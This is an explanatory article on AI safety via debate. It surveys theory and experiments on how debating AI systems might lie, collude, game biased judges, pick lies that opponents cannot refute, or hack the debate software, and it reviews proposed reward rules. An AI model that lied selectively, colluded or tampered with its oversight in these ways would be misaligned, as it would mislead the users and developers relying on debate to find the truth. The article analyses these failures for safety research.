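After one round, optimal debaters would both answer 80%, although both know that the right figure is 11%. (In the longer debates, the side with only one good fact fills its remaining turns with irrelevant ones.)

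Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting some bad debates by checking whether the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches is on, and the judge expects nearly all of them to be off, but they are all on. Each time a debater reveals another switch, the judge confidently changes sides, so the last speaker can get almost any result. A large difference between the two orders therefore suggests that the debate's result is far from the truth.

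A debate can pass the test even when the judge's estimate is wrong. In the earlier debate about whether all ten switches were on, the judge would reach the same wrong estimate whoever spoke first.

Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work, but they suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities. Suppose the right starting probability for a claim is 50%, and a single fact multiplies the claim's odds by eight. The judge should end at 89%, but a judge who started at 10% would end at only 47%. With no other evidence to reveal, both debaters would do best to answer 47%.

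### People as judges

Two experiments in 2026 tested how well people judge when they start with a mistaken belief or face a manipulative debater.

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and divided them among five procedures. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For each topic, the researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

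The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when a single model argued for one side and answered the judge's questions (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for the more confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain that drop. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt a mistaken general belief, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% after it. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably knew many of the facts already.

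The human results show that debate can correct a mistaken belief, but they don't show that people meet the condition for optimal play. More than 40% of the judges were still wrong after the debate, and one in four verdicts was wrong even among the most confident quarter or so. The researchers assigned the statements, so a debater could not look for the falsehood people would most easily believe. They acknowledge that their experiment tests how judges do on average, while the argument about optimal play depends on the worst case.

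The other experiment came closer to the worst case. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches with one of four techniques: building the case around an early piece of information, adding length, using jargon, or committing logical fallacies. They did this to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others, to separate the effect of the technique from the effect of being right. There were 68 debates in total, including an unaltered one for each story.

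Each of 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a bonus by naming the real culprit. The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. This filter is a crude version of the search an optimal debater would make. A debater that could search directly for what persuades people might find something more persuasive.

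But the other side's speeches did not change. If Alice commits a fallacy, an optimal Bob will point it out, and in this experiment he had no chance to. The judges therefore gave their verdicts at points where optimal debaters would have continued. The study shows that people are vulnerable to these techniques when nobody answers them. The argument depends on whether people remain vulnerable after hearing the best available answer, which the study did not test.

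### Allowing for errors in unknown places

If nobody can find all of the judge's errors, a debate could instead require arguments that hold up despite some of them. Irving (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for the UK AI Security Institute. He assumes the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which.

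Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all the questions and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any errors within that limit.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.2%, so Bob can replace two answers. If Alice's case depends on one answer, he changes it and wins. If she has three arguments, each sufficient alone and dependent on a different answer, he can spoil only two. In the earlier calculation, a second rebuttal only made it less likely that the judge's errors would cause a true answer to lose. Here, a true answer loses unless Alice has enough independent support for it to survive every possible pair of errors.

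Bob's list of questions could be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. After each reply, the developer resets Cliff to the saved state, so his answers can't depend on earlier ones. The developer can also test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. The difficulty is that Cliff has to have planned his rejections before the debate begins.

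It also matters which questions the fraction refers to. A judge might be wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer every debate to one of the questions the judge gets wrong. Developers can observe which questions the debaters bring to the judge, but they would still have to assume that the judge answers nearly all of them correctly.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's, so an experiment can't simply measure the error rate. Dai also doubted that a small ε would restrict Bob much. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular program ever stops, and ε is a fraction of all possible programs. The answers relevant to that program are such a tiny fraction of the total that Bob could replace them all without exceeding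 ε.

Irving replied that teams of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would give some evidence about the error rate if developers also know which questions to sample. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This would show how many errors their debates can tolerate without measuring how many the judge makes. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what keeps the system competitive instead of by what is safe.

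## Why must the rewards be zero-sum?

A debate helps the judge only if each debater tries to expose the other's mistakes, and whether they try depends on their rewards. If both could do well by leaving each other's errors unchallenged, two capable systems might collude by agreeing on a falsehood, and the judge would hear no argument against it.

### A lie that both debaters tell

Suppose a buyer asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, whether a second-hand car is sound. Both debaters know that its gearbox is failing, and the buyer can confirm the fault once either of them mentions it. The debaters answer at the same time. Under zero-sum rewards, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and if they give the same answer, each wins half the time. The last column shows their average rewards if the developer also gives each debater 0.6 whenever they agree, hoping to encourage constructive discussions.

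| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Zero-sum rewards (Alice, Bob) | With 0.6 each for agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the car is sound | the car is sound | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| the gearbox is failing | the car is sound | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| the car is sound | the gearbox is failing | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| the gearbox is failing | the gearbox is failing | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.1, 1.1 |

With zero-sum rewards, either debater can raise their reward from 0.5 to 1 by abandoning the shared lie and reporting the fault. With the bonus, doing so lowers their reward from 1.1 to 1, so the shared lie becomes a Nash equilibrium. The shared truth is also an equilibrium, but it gives the debaters the same rewards as the lie, so they have no incentive to choose it instead.

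A smaller bonus still protects lies that are hard to expose. If the judge would believe a report of the fault with probability *p*, and the bonus is *b*, a debater gains by reporting it only when *p* is greater than 0.5 + *b*. With a bonus of 0.1, a debater would keep quiet about any fault if the judge had less than a 60% chance of believing the report.

The same danger led Irving and colleagues to reject rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. They had considered this because they were uneasy about training AI systems to be as convincing as possible, which sounds a lot like training them to deceive. Later designs have kept the zero-sum rule. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, defines a debate as a two-player zero-sum game and counts it a success only if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions.

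Agents can collude without planning to. *PROVE* (2026) describes a game in which language-model agents accept or reject a peer's work. If the work is correct with probability *p*, an agent expects 10*p* points for accepting it without evidence and 10(1 − *p*) for rejecting it. When 80% of the work is correct, accepting earns an average of 8 points and rejecting earns 2, so agents that learn from this feedback drift towards approving everything. A penalty for approving bad work can fix this, but the penalty has to grow without limit as the peer becomes more reliable.

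### Debaters who meet again

If the debaters remember earlier debates, they could also trade favours. Suppose that in every debate, each makes one mistake the other could expose. If only one debater exposes a mistake, that debater wins. If both do, or neither does, each wins half the time. Suppose also that the developer adds 0.3 to both rewards when neither exposes a mistake.

In a single debate, Alice should attack, because she gets 1 instead of 0.8 if Bob says nothing, and 0.5 instead of 0 if he attacks too. But over ten debates, a truce earns each of them 8. If Alice breaks it in the first debate and they attack each other in the other nine, she earns only 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Game theorists call this a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Fear of retaliation can sustain the truce, provided neither player knows which debate will be the last.

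Without the bonus, Alice earns 5 from ten debates under the truce, and still earns 5.5 if she breaks it. Bob's retaliation doesn't hurt her, because she averages 0.5 whether they attack each other or not. As Irving and colleagues point out, a player in a repeated zero-sum game can always do at least as well by treating each round as separate. So remembering past debates doesn't change optimal play.

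### An objection that might confuse the judge

Vojtěch Kovařík argued in 2020 that well-meant changes to the rewards would probably break debate. The alignment researcher Abram Demski quotes this argument in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a post that reaches the opposite conclusion. Kovařík agrees that penalising both sides when nothing is settled, or rewarding both when both make good proposals, might improve ordinary human discussions. But suppose a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

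Suppose the debater has an even chance of winning by saying nothing. If the debater objects instead, the judge gets confused 10% of the time, and the debater wins 55% of the remaining debates. Objecting therefore leads to 49.5% wins, 40.5% losses and 10% confusion.

| The debater | Debater's average reward | Opponent's average reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| says nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| objects, and confusion counts as a draw | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1 |
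| objects, and confusion counts as a loss for both | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.9 |

The debater should object if confusion counts as a draw, but keep quiet if it counts as a loss for both sides, in which case the judge never hears about a fatal flaw. The margin is small and depends on how one reads the example. If the debater won 55% of all debates, including the confusing ones, objecting would be the better choice under either rule.

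Kovařík argues that once the debaters' total reward can vary, they have to weigh exposing flaws against keeping the total high. He suggests testing any proposed change by imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people, and asking whether the change gives them a conflict of interest.

A draw that splits the reward equally keeps the game zero-sum, but it may not help in training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with debates that allowed draws did no better than training a model without a critic.

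### Should a debater be able to concede?

Zero-sum rewards give a debater a reason to attack true answers as well as false ones. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained a critic, Bob, to respond to Alice's solutions to maths problems. One version of Bob's instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm any correct solution. But Bob lost whatever Alice gained. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, and his criticisms became as nitpicking as those of a Bob told to argue against her.

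Demski was worried about a related problem. In an ordinary debate, a debater who has told one lie and been caught is going to lose anyway, so it makes sense to defend the lie with another. He proposed scoring each statement separately:

- A statement that seems to refute the previous one earns 1 point.
- The debater whose statement it refutes loses 2 points.
- Conceding, or saying something unconvincing, earns nothing and costs nothing further.

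The scores accumulate, and the debate has some chance of ending after each turn. In Demski's example, a user asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI recommends buying a kitten. The other objects that the user may have to move somewhere that bans pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work. The first replies that a friend would adopt the kitten and that the user's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second concedes. Each has gained 1 point and lost 2, so both finish with −1.

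The loss for a refuted lie has to be larger than the gain from telling it. Suppose both were 1 point, the debate had a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and Bob could refute every lie. If Alice has just lost a point for lying, a second lie earns her 1 point and then loses her 1 point 90% of the time, for an average gain of 0.1. She should keep lying, because the debate might end before Bob can reply. If a refuted lie loses her 2 points, the second lie is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average, and she should concede.

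Rohin, a commenter on the post, replied that the ordinary rules already favour honesty under Demski's assumptions. A caught liar can keep arguing, but will still lose if the honest debater eventually makes a point that has no convincing reply. If every argument, true or false, has a rebuttal that would convince the judge, honest and dishonest play look the same to the players, and no way of scoring the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium.

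Rohin also pointed out that the new scoring can leave a lie unchallenged. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood. Bob can refute it and gain 1 point, but Alice may then fool the judge with a false rebuttal, and Bob would lose 2. If the chance of that is above 50%, he does better by conceding immediately. Under zero-sum rewards he would object, since conceding means losing. Demski agreed that this was "really bad", and later added a note to the post admitting that it gave little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scores. He still hoped that false rebuttals, even if they always exist, would be harder to find than true ones.

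Demski had another reason for wanting both debaters to have the option of honesty. If developers could one day detect lying inside a neural network, they might want to penalise it during training. But when the first debater has given the true answer, the second can win only by arguing for something false, so the penalty would work against the reward for winning. Rohin replied that this is a problem only when the debaters take turns to answer, because both can be honest if they answer at the same time.

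Irving and colleagues had already suggested two ways to discourage debaters from defending their lies while keeping the rewards zero-sum. One is to bring in a new pair of debaters at each step and have the judge pick a winner from each pair. A debater brought in at the seventh step then has no reason to defend a lie told at the second. The drawback is that the judge has to evaluate single statements from the middle of a debate, which is like asking a novice at Go to identify which moves were mistakes instead of who won.

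The other option is to replace the simple win or loss with a score between −1 and 1 for Alice, and give Bob the opposite score. Suppose Alice is slightly behind and would score −0.2 if she stayed honest. A wild lie has a 20% chance of scoring 1 and an 80% chance of scoring −1. If only winning counted, she should tell the lie, because she would certainly lose by staying honest. But the lie's average score is −0.6, so she should stay honest if she is rewarded by score.

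### Debaters who work together

Other researchers have dropped the competition. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of using pairs of language models to find errors in another model's answers. In the competitive version, the models were assigned opposite positions, and they invented evidence and made overconfident claims. Four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger model working alone, on a measure that gives most weight to catching errors. When the models had to seek consensus, they tended to echo each other, and a strong model would give up a correct judgement to agree with a weak one. Only the third version, which told the models to supply missing evidence and accept each other's good points, beat the stronger single model on average.

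The consensus result supports the worry about rewarding agreement. The cooperative version's success is harder to apply to debate training, because Chen and colleagues only instructed the models and did not train them on the outcome. In the theory behind their method, each debater's reward is the amount of information its message provides about the right answer. Measuring that requires knowing the right answer, so a developer who needs debate to find out what is true can't use this reward.

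*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains two agents together, one to talk to users and one to give that agent feedback, and rewards both for responses that are safe without refusing too much. This seems reasonable when the developer can score the responses reliably. But if the scoring has a weakness, both agents gain by exploiting it and neither gains by pointing it out.

Kenton and colleagues tested something close to collusion in one of their experiments. They told Alice to give wrong answers, and told Bob to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion, which meant defending her wrong answers. At first, Bob often missed or accepted glaring errors. By the end of training, Alice was ignoring her instructions and solving problems about as accurately as in normal debates, while Bob was still inventing errors that the judge believed. But Alice also learned to ignore her instructions when she trained without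 Bob, so the experiment shows that rewards can override instructions but is weaker evidence on whether competition can break up collusion.

### What zero-sum rewards leave open

Opposed rewards give each debater a reason to expose the other's errors, but not the ability. Two copies of one model may have learned the same falsehood, in which case neither can correct it. Sometimes both know that an argument is flawed but neither can find the flaw. Buhl and colleagues note that in ordinary debate, a dishonest debater can use such arguments to force a draw.

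Irving's worry about slightly wrong answers also remains. Suppose both debaters say a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, when the right figure is 39.5. If one gave the right figure, the other would call it pedantry, and the judge would side with the correction only 45% of the time. A debater would earn 0.45 on average by correcting the error and 0.5 by leaving it, so neither has an incentive to correct it, even without a bonus for agreement.

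Debaters with different beliefs can still make deals when the total reward is fixed. If Alice and Bob each think that a more technical debate would give them a 70% chance of winning, both will use more jargon, although at least one of them must be wrong. Copies of the same model are less likely to disagree in this way.

The total is also fixed only for the rewards that depend on the verdict. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who mainly want the human to pick their answer but also slightly prefer the human to be wrong. (Training might or might not produce such a preference.) In the model, there are two possible answers, the debaters state theirs one after another, and the true answer is slightly easier to support.

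Suppose each debater wants to be picked but also slightly prefers the human to be wrong. With two debaters, both tell the truth, because the second would beat the first by correcting a lie. With three, the answer with more supporters wins. If the first two disagree, the third has the same chance of being picked whichever side it joins, so it joins the false side because it slightly prefers the human to be wrong. The other two can foresee this, so all three lie. Sornwanee also shows that if the false answer is slightly easier to support, two debaters will both lie even if they slightly prefer the human to be right.

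Debate experiments don't necessarily test whether debaters will oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), for example, acknowledges that its experiments assume both debaters will faithfully argue against each other.

Finally, the debaters might change the game. Irving and colleagues imagine a very capable Alice who hacks the software running the debates so that both debaters win every time. They point out that Bob could win by reporting her, but that guarantees him only one win. Over ten debates he would average 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 wins, compared with 10 if he kept quiet. Even if he cared only about the current debate, he would win whether or not he reported her.

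The judge could collude too. Human judges are expensive, so developers may train a model to imitate their verdicts. Buhl and colleagues warn that this model could deliberately misrepresent what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

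## Does lying pay against an opponent who makes mistakes?

Optimal debaters tell the truth because they expect the strongest reply. If the opponent often misses that reply, lying may give a debater a better chance of winning, even when every lie can be refuted.

### Playing safe and playing to win

In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to pick each move with probability 1/3. It breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

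| Strategy | Average score against this opponent | Average score against the strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| one third each | 0 | 0 |
| always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

Always playing paper is the best response to this opponent, but anyone who notices the habit can beat it by playing scissors every time. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) proposes that a program try to exploit an opponent only if that opponent's play is far enough from the equilibrium.

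*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured both qualities in 43 programs from old tournaments, some of them deliberately weak. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds.

| Program | Average score per match | Heaviest average defeat by any of the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| random play | 0 | 9 |
| Greenberg, a tournament winner | 288 | 4 |

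(Random play can't lose on average, and the 9 comes from noise in the simulations.) Greenberg predicts its opponents' moves from their past moves, so it beats weak opponents heavily and gives strong ones almost nothing to exploit. Similarly, a debater could tell the truth to opponents who would catch a lie and lie to those who wouldn't.

A program's score also depends on which opponents it trains against. A program that Lanctot and colleagues trained against the 43 opponents averaged 258 points. The basic learning programs that trained only against another copy of the same learner averaged 18 points at most.

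### When a lie becomes worth telling

Suppose Bob gives the true answer in a debate. If Alice gives it too, each wins half the time. If she lies, she wins unless Bob finds a refutation and convinces the judge of it. If he does this with probability *r*, she wins with probability 1 − *r*, so lying gives her a better chance of winning than telling the truth whenever *r* is below one half.

The argument from optimal play in effect sets *r* to 1. In practice, *r* is the chance that Bob finds the flaw in a lie multiplied by the chance that the judge accepts his refutation. If Bob finds the flaw in 80% of lies and the judge accepts 60% of his refutations, *r* is 48% and Alice should lie, even though Bob and the judge each succeed more often than not.

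Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. If Bob found every lie in the example, *r* would rise to 60% and lying would no longer be an advantage. But if the judge accepted only 45% of refutations, lying would still be an advantage even if Bob found every lie.

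It makes no difference if Bob sometimes lies as well. Say he tells the same lie with probability *q*, and Alice is as good at refuting it as he is. Her chances of winning are:

- with the truth, (1 − *q*)/2 + *qr*
- with the lie, (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) + *q*/2

The lie's advantage is the difference between these, which simplifies to ½ − *r*. Because *q* cancels out, two debaters who are equally bad at refuting a lie should both tell it. Irving and colleagues point out that debate needs opponents of similar strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Self-play makes the debaters equally strong by using one network for both roles, but lying still has the advantage if *r* is below one half for both.

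The threshold changes if Bob attacks Alice's answer instead of giving his own, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues. If a true answer survives his attack with probability *t*, Alice does better by lying when a lie's chance of surviving, 1 − *r*, is greater than *t*. If true answers survive 90% of the time, a lie has to survive more than 90% of the time. But in preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, Bob won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's bias towards long critiques. If true answers lose nearly as often as false ones, Alice gains little by being right.

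The experiment with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives a rough estimate of *r*. After the debates, 57.6% of verdicts were for the true statement, so the debater defending the false one won 42.4% of the time. On average, choosing the falsehood against a truthful opponent would have lowered a debater's chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. But with 507 participants spread over five procedures, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the actual rate of correct verdicts could be slightly below one half.

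By the same calculation, the falsehood won less often with two of the stronger AI judges. It won about 10% of the time with GPT-5.2 and about 21% with Claude Sonnet 4, so lying would have been a bad strategy with either.

### Lying only where it works

Some lies are easier to refute than others. Suppose that out of 100 questions, Bob refutes 95% of lies about the 80 that are easy to check, but only 20% of lies about the other 20. If Bob always tells the truth, Alice can expect the following results.

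| Alice's policy | Wins on the 80 easy questions | Wins on the 20 hard questions | Total wins | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always tell the truth | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| always lie | 4 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| lie only on the hard questions | 40 | 16 | 56 | 20 |

The best policy produces 20 false answers, even though Bob would refute 80% of lies on average. A developer who measured only that average would think lying was a very bad strategy.

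To use this policy, Alice has to recognise the hard questions. If she can't tell them from the easy ones at all, she should go by Bob's average refutation rate of 80% and always tell the truth. If she picks out all 20 hard questions but also picks 20 easy ones by mistake, Bob would refute 57.5% of lies about those 40, so she should still be honest. If she picks only 10 easy ones by mistake, the rate falls to 45%, and she should lie about all 30. Alice becomes dishonest because she has got better at predicting Bob, even though Bob's ability to refute lies hasn't changed.

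This is a problem for the user, who will probably also find the hard questions hard to check. Testing the debater on questions with known answers could be misleading if those questions are mostly easy.

### Nearly optimal play

The argument for honesty works backwards from the strongest replies, which nearly optimal debaters don't always make, so Irving and colleagues can only hope that such debaters will be honest. They expect the debaters' behaviour to depend heavily on the judge's instructions, particularly on how much the judge values a better argument compared with the exposure of a flaw. They treat whether nearly optimal debaters are honest as a separate question from whether training can get close to optimal play.

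In game theory, two players' strategies form an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, if neither player can raise their average reward by more than ε by changing only their own strategy. A Nash equilibrium is the case where ε is zero.

The definition limits what the debaters could gain, which is different from limiting how often they lie. Suppose both tell the same lies on a fraction *f* of questions, and that *r* is the best refutation rate anyone could achieve against those lies. Switching from a lie to the truth gains *r* − ½, so either debater could gain *f*(*r* − ½) by giving up lying altogether. If ε is one percentage point, they can lie this often:

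| Best achievable refutation rate | Cost of each lie, in percentage points | Share of answers that can be lies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 2% |
| 75% | 25 | 4% |
| 60% | 10 | 10% |
| 52% | 2 | 50% |
| 51% | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, both debaters always lie, yet becoming honest would raise either debater's win rate by less than two percentage points. At an exact equilibrium, both would always tell the truth.

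The first row is much more encouraging. If a skilled opponent could always refute a lie, nearly optimal debaters would rarely tell one. So it is reasonable to hope that near-optimal play will be mostly honest when the judge reliably recognises a refutation, but less so as the judge's verdicts become more random. The problem is worse if training responds only weakly to small differences in reward, because a lie that lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point is hard to distinguish from bad luck.

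Kovařík and Carey use ε differently, calling a debate ε-truth promoting if every equilibrium leads to an answer within ε of the truth. Their definition allows for errors in the answer but still assumes that the debaters play optimally.

### Taking risks when behind

In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight even if it will probably make the defeat worse. Suppose careful play would lose by 5 points, while a fight has a 20% chance of winning by 10 and an 80% chance of losing by 30. The fight worsens the average result from −5 to −22, but the player should still start it, because only winning counts and the fight raises the chance of winning from zero to 20%.

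A debater can be in the same position. Alice might have the right answer but have defended it so badly that she will lose if she continues honestly. She has nothing to lose by trying a lie that has any chance of working. Irving and colleagues note that taking risks can also be useful, since a losing debater might search for a subtle argument that turns out to be important. But the debater could also take a risk by misleading the judge, which may be easier.

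Scoring debates between −1 and 1, as they suggest, would make a wild lie less attractive to a debater who is slightly behind. Let *s* be the score Alice would get by staying honest. Suppose her lie scores −1 if Bob refutes it, which happens with probability *r*, and 1 if the judge believes it. Its average score is then 1 − 2*r*, so she does better by lying if *r* is below (1 − *s*)/2.

| If Alice stays honest | She should lie for a simple win or loss if | She should lie for a graded score if |
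|---|---|---|
| she wins narrowly (0.4) | never | *r* is below 30% |
| the debate is even (0) | *r* is below 50% | *r* is below 50% |
| she loses narrowly (−0.2) | *r* is below 100% | *r* is below 60% |
| she loses heavily (−0.8) | *r* is below 100% | *r* is below 90% |

Graded scores discourage lying most when a debater is narrowly behind. They do little to deter a debater who is far behind, and they give one who is narrowly ahead a new reason to lie, because a successful lie could turn a small win into a big one.

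The judge also has to provide more information than which debater won. Irving and colleagues weren't sure how to ask people for such scores, but suggested that noisy verdicts could serve the same purpose. Kenton and colleagues do something similar: they ask their AI judge for eight independent votes and reward each debater with its share of them. If Alice's honest case would get three votes, her reward is 0.375. A lie that has a 20% chance of winning all eight votes, and otherwise wins none, gets her only 0.2 on average. If the whole reward went to whoever won the majority, the honest case would get her nothing and she should lie.

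In Kovařík and Carey's model, a debater's score is the distance of the opponent's answer from the judge's final estimate, minus the distance of their own answer. If the judge ends at 0.9, answering 0.4 instead of 0.9 lowers a debater's score by 0.5, while answering 0.89 lowers it by only 0.01. Nearly optimal debaters could therefore give slightly wrong answers often but very wrong ones only rarely, at least if the judge's estimate is right.

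### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested whether honesty wins in debates over handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The judge finished learning to recognise digits from random pixels before the debates began. They did not train the judge and debaters together because the judge would have needed the right answers during the games, and real debates are meant for questions whose answers nobody can supply.

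Both debaters saw the whole image, and each kept the role of honest debater or liar throughout. They revealed four or six pixels in total and couldn't lie about what a pixel contained. The judge then scored how well the revealed pixels fitted each digit.

These debaters had no training. Before each move, they ran 10,000 trials of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many possible continuations. Because they could consult the judge directly during the search, they avoided the mistakes a trained model might make on new images.

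In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the debater whose digit got the higher score won. The liar won the image if any of the nine possible lies worked. In the other version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge gave its highest score to any wrong digit.

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar doesn't commit | Honest wins, liar commits |
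|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The fairest comparison is between random pixels and debate without commitment, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both. With six pixels, letting the debaters choose the pixels raised accuracy by 15 points. Making the liar commit to a digit added nearly as much again. An honest debater who knows the opponent will say 8 can look for the pixels that best distinguish the true digit from an 8, without guarding against eight other lies.

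The honest debater also won more often when it spoke second. With six pixels and commitment, it won 90.4% of the time going second and 87.4% going first. Without commitment, the figures were 81.5% and 67.4%.

The paper argues that if the honest debater wins against any liar, honesty is the optimal strategy. This is right for the 88.9% of images where no lie works. On the other 11.1%, at least one lie wins, and a debater who could choose separately for each image would lie. Against an opponent who always told the truth, this debater would win half of the 88.9% and all of the 11.1%, or 55.6%, compared with 50% for always telling the truth and 11.1% for always lying.

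So the experiment shows that a debater who is always honest does much better than one who always lies. Because the roles were fixed, it didn't test whether a debater could do even better by choosing when to lie.

The experiment also leaves open what two such debaters would do against each other, because Irving and colleagues ran no games between two liars. Perhaps 8 beats the true answer 5, 3 beats 8, and 5 beats 3. The debaters would then have to mix their answers, as in rock-paper-scissors, and would sometimes tell the truth. A later version of the experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, has a debater propose its own answer. It also calculates the optimal moves exactly and trains the judge on the parts of the image that the debaters choose to show, rather than random parts.

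Lying may be harder when debaters can talk. Irving and colleagues also built a game in which two people debate whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob says it's a dog and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to invent something else. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found that lying was extremely difficult if the players knew what they were doing. But both players could see the whole photograph, and the players ended up arguing about details that the judge could check with one pixel.

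### Do language models argue better for what they believe?

If debaters are less persuasive when they argue against their own beliefs, lies will be easier to beat. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), some of whom later ran the experiment with 507 people, tested this on language models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. These questions have no agreed answers, so the study compares debaters' arguments with their beliefs and can't show whether the truth won.

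The researchers asked four models 300 questions several times in different words. They treated a consistent answer as a belief, which they admit is a fairly weak test, and kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently. The models then debated one another in three turns of about 200 words each, and every model argued both sides. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

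Carro and colleagues rated the debaters with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. When both debaters spoke at once, o3 scored 111, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13, GPT-4o scored −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −88. All four scored higher when arguing for what they believed than when arguing against it.

Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own opinions could also explain it. When both debaters spoke at once, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were arguing. One question was whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. If the debaters and the judge all disapprove of cheating, the debater defending it argues against both its own belief and the judge's. The study didn't measure the judge's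 beliefs, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Another test suggested the opposite. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, without being told which one matched the model's belief. It tended to rate the arguments against that belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so lead to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they don't know whether this applies to AI.

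The models' choice of which side to defend bears more directly on the best-response problem. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model, then asked which side it wanted to argue in order to win. The models often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed to favour, but rarely abandoned it without the description. Expecting an opponent had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often when they would be the judge's only adviser, while o3 and GPT-4o switched more often when they expected an opponent.

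## What has been proved for debaters with limited computing power?

Bob can miss the flaw in a lie because he is careless or because finding it would take more computation than any machine can perform. Irving and colleagues excluded the second possibility from their 2018 theorem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Later researchers have looked for rules under which honest debaters with realistic computing limits still win.

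### Flaws that neither debater can find

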